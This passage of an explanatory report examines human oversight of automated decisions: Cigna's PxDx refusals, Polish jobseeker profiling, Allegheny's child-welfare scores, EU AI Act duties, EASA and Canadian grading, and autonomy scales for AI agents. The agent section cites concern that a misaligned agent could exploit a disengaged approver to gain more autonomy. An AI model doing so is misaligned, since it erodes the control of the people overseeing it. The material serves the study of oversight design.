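The paper also takes a stricter view of reliance than a court might. It treats a process as equivalent to an automated one if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it advises organisations to presume that the system is acting autonomously and to design their oversight accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that Durham police used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating.

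Many of the paper's recommendations concern the employer, because an individual reviewer can't fix a bad workplace. Reviewers need enough time, suitable expertise, an interface that encourages them to think, and assurance that overriding the software won't damage their careers. The European Commission's research centre ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A bank could therefore give its officers time and authority and still get unfair refusals if the officers believe that is what the bank wants.

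Training should include examples of the system's failures, since research has found that seeing them in training can reduce automation bias. For decisions that aren't urgent, reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the system's. This makes it harder to agree out of habit, and it lets an auditor compare their first and final judgments. If a reviewer's first judgments often differ from the system's but her final ones almost never do, she is probably deferring to it.

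The paper also recommends having a second person check important decisions. That person can review the first person's conclusion, or both can decide separately without knowing what the other thinks. Uber's rule that two employees had to agree seems similar, but its value would depend on whether the second employee judged the case independently or just signed off on the first one's decision.

Reviewing a sample of decisions takes less work than reviewing all of them, and may be the only practical option when there are thousands a day. But the EDPS warns that this review usually happens after the harm, and that it doesn't help people whose cases fall outside the sample. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's output is less certain.

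The paper uses airport security as an example of how to keep reviewers alert when errors are rare. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed them. This seeded test also measures the share of planted threats that screeners catch. The paper ends by calling for standard metrics of how well human oversight works, but it doesn't choose any. A bank could start by measuring the share of planted wrong refusals that its officers stop.

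## Reviewers who almost never disagreed with the machine

Outsiders can rarely test another organisation's reviewers by planting a false case in its files, so they usually have to judge them from records the organisation keeps for its own purposes, such as how fast staff work or how often they change a result. Such records revealed how doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed refusals, and how clerks in Polish job centres handled a computer's assessment of unemployed people. In both systems, a person formally made the decision.

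### What Cigna's doctors signed

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It handles bills for tests and treatments that patients have already had. The software checks whether Cigna accepts the diagnosis on the bill for that procedure. If so, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, to be refused.

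Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former employees said the doctors signed PxDx refusals in batches without opening any patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one of them said, adding that 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

Alan Muney, who led the team that built PxDx, said it had saved billions of dollars. Cigna used to pay small claims without looking at them, because an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars, but PxDx made small claims cheap to refuse. In 2014, Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list after estimating that this would lead to over 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million.

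One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed that the patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a deficiency. Cigna wrote that the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The first doctor was unlikely to catch the mistake without the file, but the second missed it despite having information from the patient's records.

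Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, including 121,000 refused by one doctor, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

### What 1.2 seconds can prove

Average time per case can rule out close review of most cases, though it can't confirm that a reviewer looked closely at any of them. The share of cases that took at least *t* seconds cannot exceed the average in seconds divided by *t*. The doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per refusal, so at most 4 per cent of the refusals could have taken 30 seconds or more, and at most 1 per cent could have taken two minutes or more, even if the doctors spent no time on the rest. The 300,000 refusals together took about 100 hours.

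Whether that is too little depends on what the doctor was supposed to do. Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The company says it automatically pays 94 per cent of PxDx claims, and that the refusals make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. The patient's doctor can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code, or appeal.

A second or so may be enough for a medical director who only has to confirm that two codes don't match. But the software has already made that comparison, so repeating it would catch little except a software fault. To catch a refusal that follows the rules but is wrong for the patient, the director would need information that the software didn't use, and 1.2 seconds is too short to find and read it.

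Cigna's lawyers also call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides in a lawsuit over PxDx, but they give no figure of their own. They say medical directors approved a refusal only after reviewing the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information on the claim.

An override rate would help here, but ProPublica's figures cover only the refusals that doctors signed, not any they declined to sign. Appeals are a partial substitute. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a US House committee wrote to Cigna about the high rate of successful appeals against PxDx decisions. Successful appeals show that doctors signed some wrong refusals, but not how many, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients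 to appeal.

### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. At that stage the judge had to accept most of the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

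The ruling does address whether a click can count as a decision. The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity. The judge described Cigna's interpretation as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and held that this conflicted with the plain language of the plans. He also wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

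Cigna won on other points. The judge dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. He also found that three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna had produced evidence that it never used PxDx on their insurance claims and those patients had offered no evidence to the contrary.

In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits that it has used PxDx to determine whether services are medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Most programmers would call a rule for matching codes an algorithm, but the label matters little for oversight, because a person still has to notice when a valid claim is refused, and a simple list can make that mistake as easily as a sophisticated model can.

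By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides were sharing witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut. They proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the patients can sue on behalf of a class. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. If the documents include logs of each doctor's sessions, those logs could settle the dispute over the average.

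### Polish clerks and the profiling of jobseekers

Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer. According to HIIG, some questions sounded open but had fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22. The software scored each entry from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, and calculated the profile from the total.

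HIIG reports that 2 per cent of the unemployed were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III. People in profile III lost access to most back-to-work programmes. They also could not appeal, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, an article by the sociologists Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska. The clerk was therefore a jobseeker's main protection against a wrong result.

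The software was meant to advise clerks, who were allowed to change a profile they thought was wrong. They did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The reasons given were lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. The labour ministry held the underlying records and wrote its own reports on why clerks changed profiles, but Panoptykon brought the pattern to wider attention.

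In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why clerks seldom overrode the algorithm's results. They point to ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, local managers and working conditions. Blind trust can't be the whole explanation, because many of the clerks were critical of the algorithm.

They also found that clerks worked around the tool without openly correcting it. For example, a clerk who picks one of 22 answers on someone's behalf could steer the score before the tool produces a result to override. The ministry's statistics would then count the case as agreement, so the clerks may have disagreed with the machine more often than the override rate suggests. These workarounds may help individual jobseekers, but they hide the problem from anyone who could fix the software.

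The clerks had grounds to object. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared the algorithm with the legislation it was based on and found discrepancies that affected people's social and employment rights. These went well beyond the adjustments needed to turn any law into code, and the ministry was responsible for many of the choices behind them.

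A later government withdrew the scheme after rights groups campaigned against it and Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled, on procedural grounds, that it violated data protection standards. Objections from clerks did not end the scheme.

### Two explanations for the same override rate

Reviewers may rarely disagree with a machine because it is usually right, or because they aren't checking its output. The Polish clerks changed one jobseeker's profile in 200. If the software was wrong about one jobseeker in 200, they might have caught every mistake, but if it was wrong about one in five, they missed at least 39 mistakes out of 40.

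Combining the override rate with time per case can narrow the possibilities, but not always. Polish clerks interviewed each jobseeker, so the time they spent would probably have looked adequate. Their difficulty came afterwards, when disagreeing with the result meant extra work and possible trouble with a manager. At Cigna, a doctor who signed every refusal might have been right each time if the software had applied a sound rule correctly. Nobody can tell from either record how many errors the reviewers stopped without first finding out which outputs were wrong.

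### A fault that tested child-welfare screeners

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made this possible. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Reports with the highest scores are investigated by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

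For a time, the software calculated some of its inputs wrongly, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been so that they could compare how screeners responded to correct and incorrect ones, much as in a seeded test, though the errors were accidental.

The screeners paid attention to the tool, and their decisions changed after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike Cigna's doctors, they could check the computer's output against information of their own, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

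The study is good evidence that people can sometimes recognise a machine's errors in real work, without knowing that anyone is testing them. It doesn't show that they catch most errors, because screeners could be less likely to follow a wrong score and still follow many wrong scores. Allegheny's scores were also supposed to be one input among several, and screeners may find it easier to disagree with a number than with a finished decision that needs only a signature.

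EDPS describes a European Commission experiment in which recruitment and lending professionals did not favour the system designed to be fairer. But unfairness may be harder to see in a single case than a conflict between a risk score and what a caller has just said.

### Green's case against requiring human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 policies that rely on such reviewers and argues that these policies can do harm. He cites evidence that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms in the way the policies expect. If so, requiring a human reviewer makes a flawed tool look acceptable without making it safe, and governments adopt algorithms that they would otherwise have had to justify or reject. The requirement also lets agencies and software vendors blame the reviewer when things go wrong.

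Green would instead require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The agency's case would then need democratic review and approval before it could use the algorithm.

The Allegheny study challenges Green's premise most directly, because it found that professionals recognised some errors under ordinary working conditions. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish scheme, offers a second reply, about why oversight fails. It argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the reviewer's surroundings. It identifies policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology as influences on clerks' oversight. Employers can change some of these. If clerks kept quiet because they feared their managers, the remedy might be to protect clerks who disagree.

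Another response is to keep the reviewers but test them. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for human oversight with continuous, rigorous assessment of whether it works. It accepts much of Green's worry, warning that oversight without such assessment could leave the people affected worse off.

These replies weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they don't undermine most of Green's proposal. If good oversight depends on working conditions, an agency should be able to show that its reviewers work under good conditions. Reviewers can become less careful as they get used to a system, so evidence from before launch may not be enough. It makes sense to combine Green's test with continued checking after launch.

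The Polish case shows why Green also wants public approval. Parliament passed the law that created the three profiles, but the government developed the profiling tool outside democratic oversight, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska noted in their earlier article. A public review of the scoring rules might have found the conflicts with the law before the clerks had to deal with them.

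## Oversight duties in the EU AI Act, European aviation and Canadian government

Green would require an agency to show that its human oversight works before it uses an algorithm. The EU's AI Act, European aviation guidance and a Canadian government directive don't go that far, but they go further than requiring a human to be involved, because their requirements are graded. The requirements depend on the risk a system poses in the AI Act, on how authority is split between person and machine in the aviation guidance, and on how much a decision affects people in the Canadian directive.

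### What overseers must be able to do under the AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a bank a credit-scoring tool, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

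The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, mostly concerns the provider. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
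- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name, and its list covers more possible failures than the data protection tests do. But the list sets out what reviewers must be able to do, so a provider can comply by delivering a tool that makes careful review possible, even if nobody at the bank carries it out.

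The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's own duties. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. It must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the bank has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and report the problem. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The duty to tell applicants still applies if an officer approves every refusal, whereas the special duties under Article 22 of the GDPR might not.

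The requirement to support reviewers could matter a great deal, since lack of time and fear of supervisors discouraged the Polish clerks from overriding their software. But Article 26 doesn't specify how much support is enough, and it lets deployers organise their own staff. A bank might train one officer well, give her 900 refusals an hour to review, and argue that it has complied.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what she may decide, what should prompt her to intervene, whom she can escalate a case to, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. These records would establish her authority and some of her ability to override the system, but would provide little evidence of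 how attentive she is.

### Proportionate oversight without a scale

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but it doesn't define grades of oversight. It doesn't specify how risky a system must be before a person has to approve each output, or when a chance to veto is enough.

Suppose two companies sell banks similar credit-scoring tools. One tool holds every refusal until an officer approves it, while the other sends refusals automatically and gives the officer a stop button. Both companies could call their measures commensurate with the risk, and the wording of Article 14 wouldn't show which is right.

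This vagueness has a reasonable defence, because the same article has to work for both exam marking and border control. The airlines found that a fixed ranking didn't work even for the different ways of flying one aircraft. A company could also meet a numerical requirement while neglecting everything it left out. But somebody eventually has to decide whether a bank has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise their own automation bias, and predicts that testing for compliance will be complex.

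Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is responsible for them, and was still working on them in December 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation postponing the high-risk duties entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. One reason for the delay was to give companies the standards before they have to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

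### What a log could prove

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let providers and deployers monitor how the system is working. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

For most systems, Article 12 doesn't require the log to include anything about the reviewer. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as using face recognition to find someone in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it. The log must identify these people and record the time of each use, the database searched and the input that produced the match. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which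 are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

The two-person check is the most exact demand on human reviewers in these articles, but the minimum log doesn't have to include how long each person looked, whether the second knew the first one's answer, or how often either of them rejects a match. Two officers who studied the faces would leave the same record as two who just clicked "confirm". An investigator could use the names in the log to find and question the officers, but the deployer could also use them to blame the officers, which was one of Green's worries.

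Fuller logs than the law requires could prove some of Article 14's demands much better than others.

| Demand | What a detailed log could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system | Someone opened an alert, and when | Whether they understood it |
| Remain aware of automation bias | How often the reviewer accepted outputs that later proved wrong | Whether they accepted them out of habit or had no way to know |
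| Interpret the output | The reviewer opened the explanation | Whether they drew the right conclusion |
| Override the output | An override occurred and took effect | Whether a reviewer who never overrides anything could do so |
| Stop the system | Someone pressed the button, and how long the system took to halt | Whether they would press it in time in an emergency |
| Have two people verify a match | Which two people confirmed it | Whether they judged it independently |

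The stop button is the easiest requirement to check, because a bank can run a drill and time how long staff take to halt the system. Checking for automation bias is hardest, because it would take something like a seeded test, in which known errors are planted in the system's output to see whether staff catch them. Articles 12, 14 and 26 don't expressly require such a test.

Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. The Cigna patient won his case seven months after his vitamin D test. If a European applicant's dispute took that long, the deployer could already have lawfully deleted the log, unless the system's purpose or another law required keeping it longer.

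### How European aviation separates its levels

Unlike Article 14, the 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts machine-learning systems into six classes. The paper guides companies that want approval for such systems. Its classes are based on the four stages of a task that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described in 2000, and on whether the human or the system has authority, meaning the power to make decisions without the other's approval.

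| Level | What the AI system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Sorts or predicts information for the user |
| 1B | Helps the user choose an action | Full | Suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Lands the aircraft, though the pilot can abandon the landing |
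| 2B | Makes some decisions itself under supervision | Partial | Shares tasks with the pilot as a virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Limited, after an alert | Flies a fleet of drones, any of which an operator can stop |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | None given |

The classes from 2A upwards differ in how much authority the user has. At Level 2, the user can intervene in everything the system does. At 3A, the user can override it only when safety or security requires it. The user has "full" authority in every class below 2B, so those classes differ only in what the machine does.

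Full authority can therefore mean very different things. A pilot reading a suggested radio frequency has it, and so does a pilot who must notice within seconds that an automatic landing is going wrong. The second pilot has a much harder job, and the level is assigned on the assumption that she is doing it. EASA's levels, like SAE's driving levels, describe the role that designers intend for the user.

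The levels still convey more than a typical product description. In September 2026, EASA showcased a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information and compare options. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "The pilot remains the decision-maker." That sentence would be true of both classes at Level 1, and a company could probably defend it at Level 2A. If the system were described as Level 1B, which seems to be the right class, readers would know that the software helps choose an action but doesn't carry it out.

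When a system ranks differently at different stages, EASA gives the whole system the highest level that any of its tasks reaches, and a company in doubt should assume the higher level. The level then stays fixed, even if the pilot turns some functions off during a flight. This is a sensible way to decide how much evidence to demand before approval, but a poor way to describe who was doing what at the moment of an accident.

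EASA tells companies not to split a system into small functions when classifying it, because functions that the user isn't supposed to oversee could push the level too high. But such functions can be dangerous because nobody in the cockpit is watching them. The Boeing 737 MAX's automated nose-down system is an example, although it didn't use machine learning and EASA's levels wouldn't have covered it.

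### The evidence that each aviation class requires

The amount of evidence a company must provide depends on the system's level and its criticality, which is how serious a failure would be. Every company must fully assess safety, information security and ethics. The other work, which varies in depth, includes showing that the system learned from suitable data, that people can work with it, and that the company has dealt with any remaining risk.

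EASA's 2025 slides mark some objectives as applying from Level 1 and others only from Level 2. Guidance on teamwork between people and AI becomes relevant at Level 2. For example, a virtual co-pilot must share an understanding of the situation with the human pilot and be able to redistribute tasks during the flight. The 2024 paper left Level 3 for later, partly because giving a system full authority raises new questions about who is accountable.

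A low level doesn't guarantee approval. The 2024 paper ruled out machine learning in the most safety-critical components for the time being, however much authority the pilot kept. This is a useful safeguard against relying too heavily on a human who may not be paying attention.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. EASA also proposes that AI tools used by aviation organisations may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies their output. This is reasonable if the checks are real, but like Article 22 of the GDPR, it tempts companies to do only a nominal check, which could spare them a lot of work.

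These levels are not yet binding. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, covering Levels 1 and 2, in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. As of September 2026, it had not published its responses or its second proposal, which will adapt these general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the final decision on the general rules for 2027. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, and took comments until 12 August.

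EASA explains on its consultation page that its November 2025 proposal responds to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 12 and 14. Aviation may therefore become one of the first fields to tie "commensurate" oversight to a scale.

### How Canada ties human involvement to impact

Canada's federal government grades the decision rather than the machine. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using an automated decision system, and to publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire with weighted answers. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the total score places the project at one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt.

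Suppose a department wants software to assess applications for a monthly disability benefit. The software will recommend approval or refusal, and an officer will sign the decision.

1. **Scope.** The officer's signature doesn't take the system outside the directive. Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only assist an officer, even when the officer makes the final decision.
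2. **Assessment.** The department answers questions about the software, its data and the decision's effects, including how long they last and whether they are reversible. A wrong refusal could leave someone short of money for months, and winning an appeal later wouldn't undo an eviction.
3. **Level.** Suppose these answers produce a score in the range for Level 3, the second highest.
4. **Safeguards.** The department must arrange a peer review, which is compulsory from Level 2 upwards, and train its staff to review and oversee the system. In the directive's 2021 text, published by the Government of Canada, a Level 3 system also needs specific points at which people can intervene, and a human must make the final decision.
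5. **Updates.** If the department later uses the software to cut off existing payments, it must revise the assessment, because the system's scope has changed.

If the same software handled a small one-off rebate, the project might score Level 1, which covers decisions with little or no impact. The software could then refuse people by itself, and the department wouldn't need a peer review.

This approach has an advantage over the data protection test because a department can't escape the directive by adding an officer who clicks "approve", and people get more protection when they have more to lose. The department also doesn't have to rank the software's autonomy, which has caused problems elsewhere.

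But the four levels lead to only two rules about who decides. In the 2021 text, software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels 1 and 2, and a human must make the final decision at Levels 3 and 4. Near the boundary between Levels 2 and 3, changing a single answer could therefore determine whether the department needs an officer to make the final decision.

The department also scores its own project. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* tells it to choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. If the question is about risk, not knowing the answer can therefore lower the impact level. EASA's rule of assuming the higher level in doubtful cases seems safer. Publishing the assessment helps because outsiders can challenge the answers, but they may know even less about the system than the department does.

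### What each rule grades

| | EU AI Act | EASA's levels | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | Risk, as high or not, and then proportionately without a scale | The machine's role and the user's authority | The impact of the decision |
| What follows from the grade | Design, staffing and logging duties | The evidence needed for approval | Peer review, training and who makes the final decision |
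| Who applies it | Provider and deployer | The company seeking approval | The department |
| What it shows about the reviewer afterwards | Who verified a biometric match | Nothing from the level itself | Nothing from the level itself |

In Canada, the stakes of a decision determine how much a person must do, whereas in aviation the company first decides how much the person will do and EASA then asks for evidence that the arrangement is safe. Canada's approach is better at preventing a department from automating a serious decision because it is cheap to do so. EASA's is better at exposing a human role that nobody could perform, because the company must describe the role in detail and support that description with evidence.

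EASA also wants AI systems to record data for monitoring safety and investigating accidents. Such recordings could help investigators work out what a pilot saw and did. But they help prevent accidents only if someone reviews them beforehand, and Uber rarely reviewed its cabin footage.

The AI Act offers another way to get better records. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and the provider may choose oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. A company selling a credit-scoring tool could instruct banks to have officers write down their own judgment before they see the score, or to test the officers regularly with wrong refusals, and a bank that ignored those instructions would be breaking the law. But providers have little reason to write demanding instructions if their competitors' tools are easier to use.

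Without something like this, a grade can stay the same while oversight weakens. The Canadian benefits officer might study every file in her first month and be signing files without reading them by her second year. Her department's system would still be at Level 3, and she would still be the human making the final decision.

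## Autonomy scales proposed for AI agents

EASA and the Canadian government grade systems that have a fixed task. An AI agent might both summarise a report and delete files for the same person, who can often choose how much of its work to approve. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several autonomy scales for such agents. Later projects have drawn heavily on one that ranks agents by the role left to the user.

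### From operator to observer

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as how far its designers intend it to work without the user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and may suggest actions | The whole plan and every decision |
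| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Can edit the plan, divide up tasks and take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or needs a sign-off | Can approve or reject, supply passwords, and choose in advance which actions need approval |
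| 5 | Observer | Plans, acts and gets around obstacles by itself | Can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels, keeping its model and tools the same. At each level, the user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At Level 3, the agent drafts a research plan and the user tells it to put off the data analysis. At Level 4, it shows the user a plan without asking for comments, and later stops to ask for a password. At Level 5, it delivers a finished report.

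The example supports the paper's main claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on simple calculations. If autonomy followed from capability, developers could treat reduced supervision as an inevitable result of better models.

Like SAE's driving levels, an agent's level describes its design, and actual use may differ. A Level 4 user is supposed to consider each request for approval but may approve requests without considering them. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions for Level 4, along with the risk that a misaligned agent could exploit a disengaged user to gain more autonomy.

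### Certifying a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit evaluator, issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the certificate would state the maximum level at which it may operate with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these would require renewal, because a new tool, for example, can change when the agent asks for approval.

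To find an agent's level, an evaluator would first have it attempt a set of tasks with no help. If it reached a chosen success rate, it would count as Level 5. Otherwise a standby user would offer approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeded. The least help it needed would determine its level.

The result of this test depends partly on the agent's capability. An agent that never asks permission and often makes mistakes might fail the tasks alone but succeed once a user advises it. The evaluator might then rate it Level 3, although in ordinary use it would consult nobody. A certificate that limits autonomy needs a different test that checks whether the agent stops when it is supposed to, even if it could continue.

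Feng and colleagues are more convincing about how certificates could improve companies' safety tests. Some of these tests check whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, such as earning its own money, without help. An agent that needs one click of approval would fail the test, but it is hardly safer than one that needs none.

### Other meanings of "Level 2"

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts SAE's six levels of driving automation to AI agents. At Level 2, the agent handles a range of tasks while the principal, the person it acts for, stays ready to take control. At Level 3, it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input on critical questions. At Level 4, it can do everything alone in certain circumstances, and at Level 5 it needs no oversight. These definitions mix what the system can do with what the person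 does, so a better model could move an agent up the scale even if its developer hadn't decided to loosen supervision.

The numbers on the two scales don't match. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 leading agents, treats Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's Level 3 as equivalent to Feng's Level 2.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) proposes a third scale, also adapted from driving, in which an agent reaches Level 3 only if it can decide when to hand control back to a human. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses this scale to place agents that send emails, run commands and manage files at Level 2, because they can't reliably recognise when a task is beyond them. On Feng's scale, an agent that did all this without asking would be at Level 4 or 5. "Level 2" could therefore describe an agent that works closely with its user, on Feng's scale, or one that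 acts alone but can't reliably recognise its limits, on Mirsky's.

### How far an agent's actions reach

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade three other properties separately from autonomy: how complex an agent's goals are, how general its abilities are, and its "efficacy", or how much it can change in the world. An agent with minor control over physical objects gets the same efficacy score as one that has moderate influence but acts only through people.

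Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, offer a simpler version for regulated workplaces. They take their autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues, with small changes, and add five levels of "agency":

1. The agent only works with text that someone gives it.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but can't change them.
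4. It can make changes that are easy to undo, such as creating a draft record.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

Autonomy determines who must approve an action, while agency includes whether anyone can undo it. A manager's approval doesn't make a mistaken payment easier to recover. Safin and Balta argue that designers should consider the two together, because an agent with less human correction should have a narrower reach. Designers can limit agency by having the agent write to a draft, which a separate step turns into the official record.

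Reversibility can be hard to judge. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public body's agent sorts incoming documents and emails each to the responsible department. They count the emails as reversible because the recipients can correct mistakes. That is fair for a misdirected receipt, but not for a confidential file, because the disclosure can't be undone once the wrong recipient has read it.

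### From levels to governance requirements

In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) use Feng's levels to recommend controls for organisations that build agents. Levels 1 and 2 indicate low risk, Levels 3 and 4 medium risk, and Level 5 high risk. The assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including the sensitivity of its data and the reversibility of its actions. A score of 3 on any dimension, or Level 5 autonomy, puts the agent in the top risk tier.

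| Tier | Examples of controls |
|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| Medium | Limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch, closer monitoring |
| High | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly board approval |

The rule that a single 3 puts a system in the top tier has a clear benefit. A tool that only advises doctors might be at Level 1 or 2 and have a low average score, but it still goes into the top tier if it uses regulated health data. Adding someone to click "approve" wouldn't move it to a lower tier.

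The autonomy level adds little, however, because autonomy is already one of the twelve dimensions. An agent without real-time oversight scores 3 on that dimension. One that acts while a person can intervene scores 2, which is enough for the medium tier.

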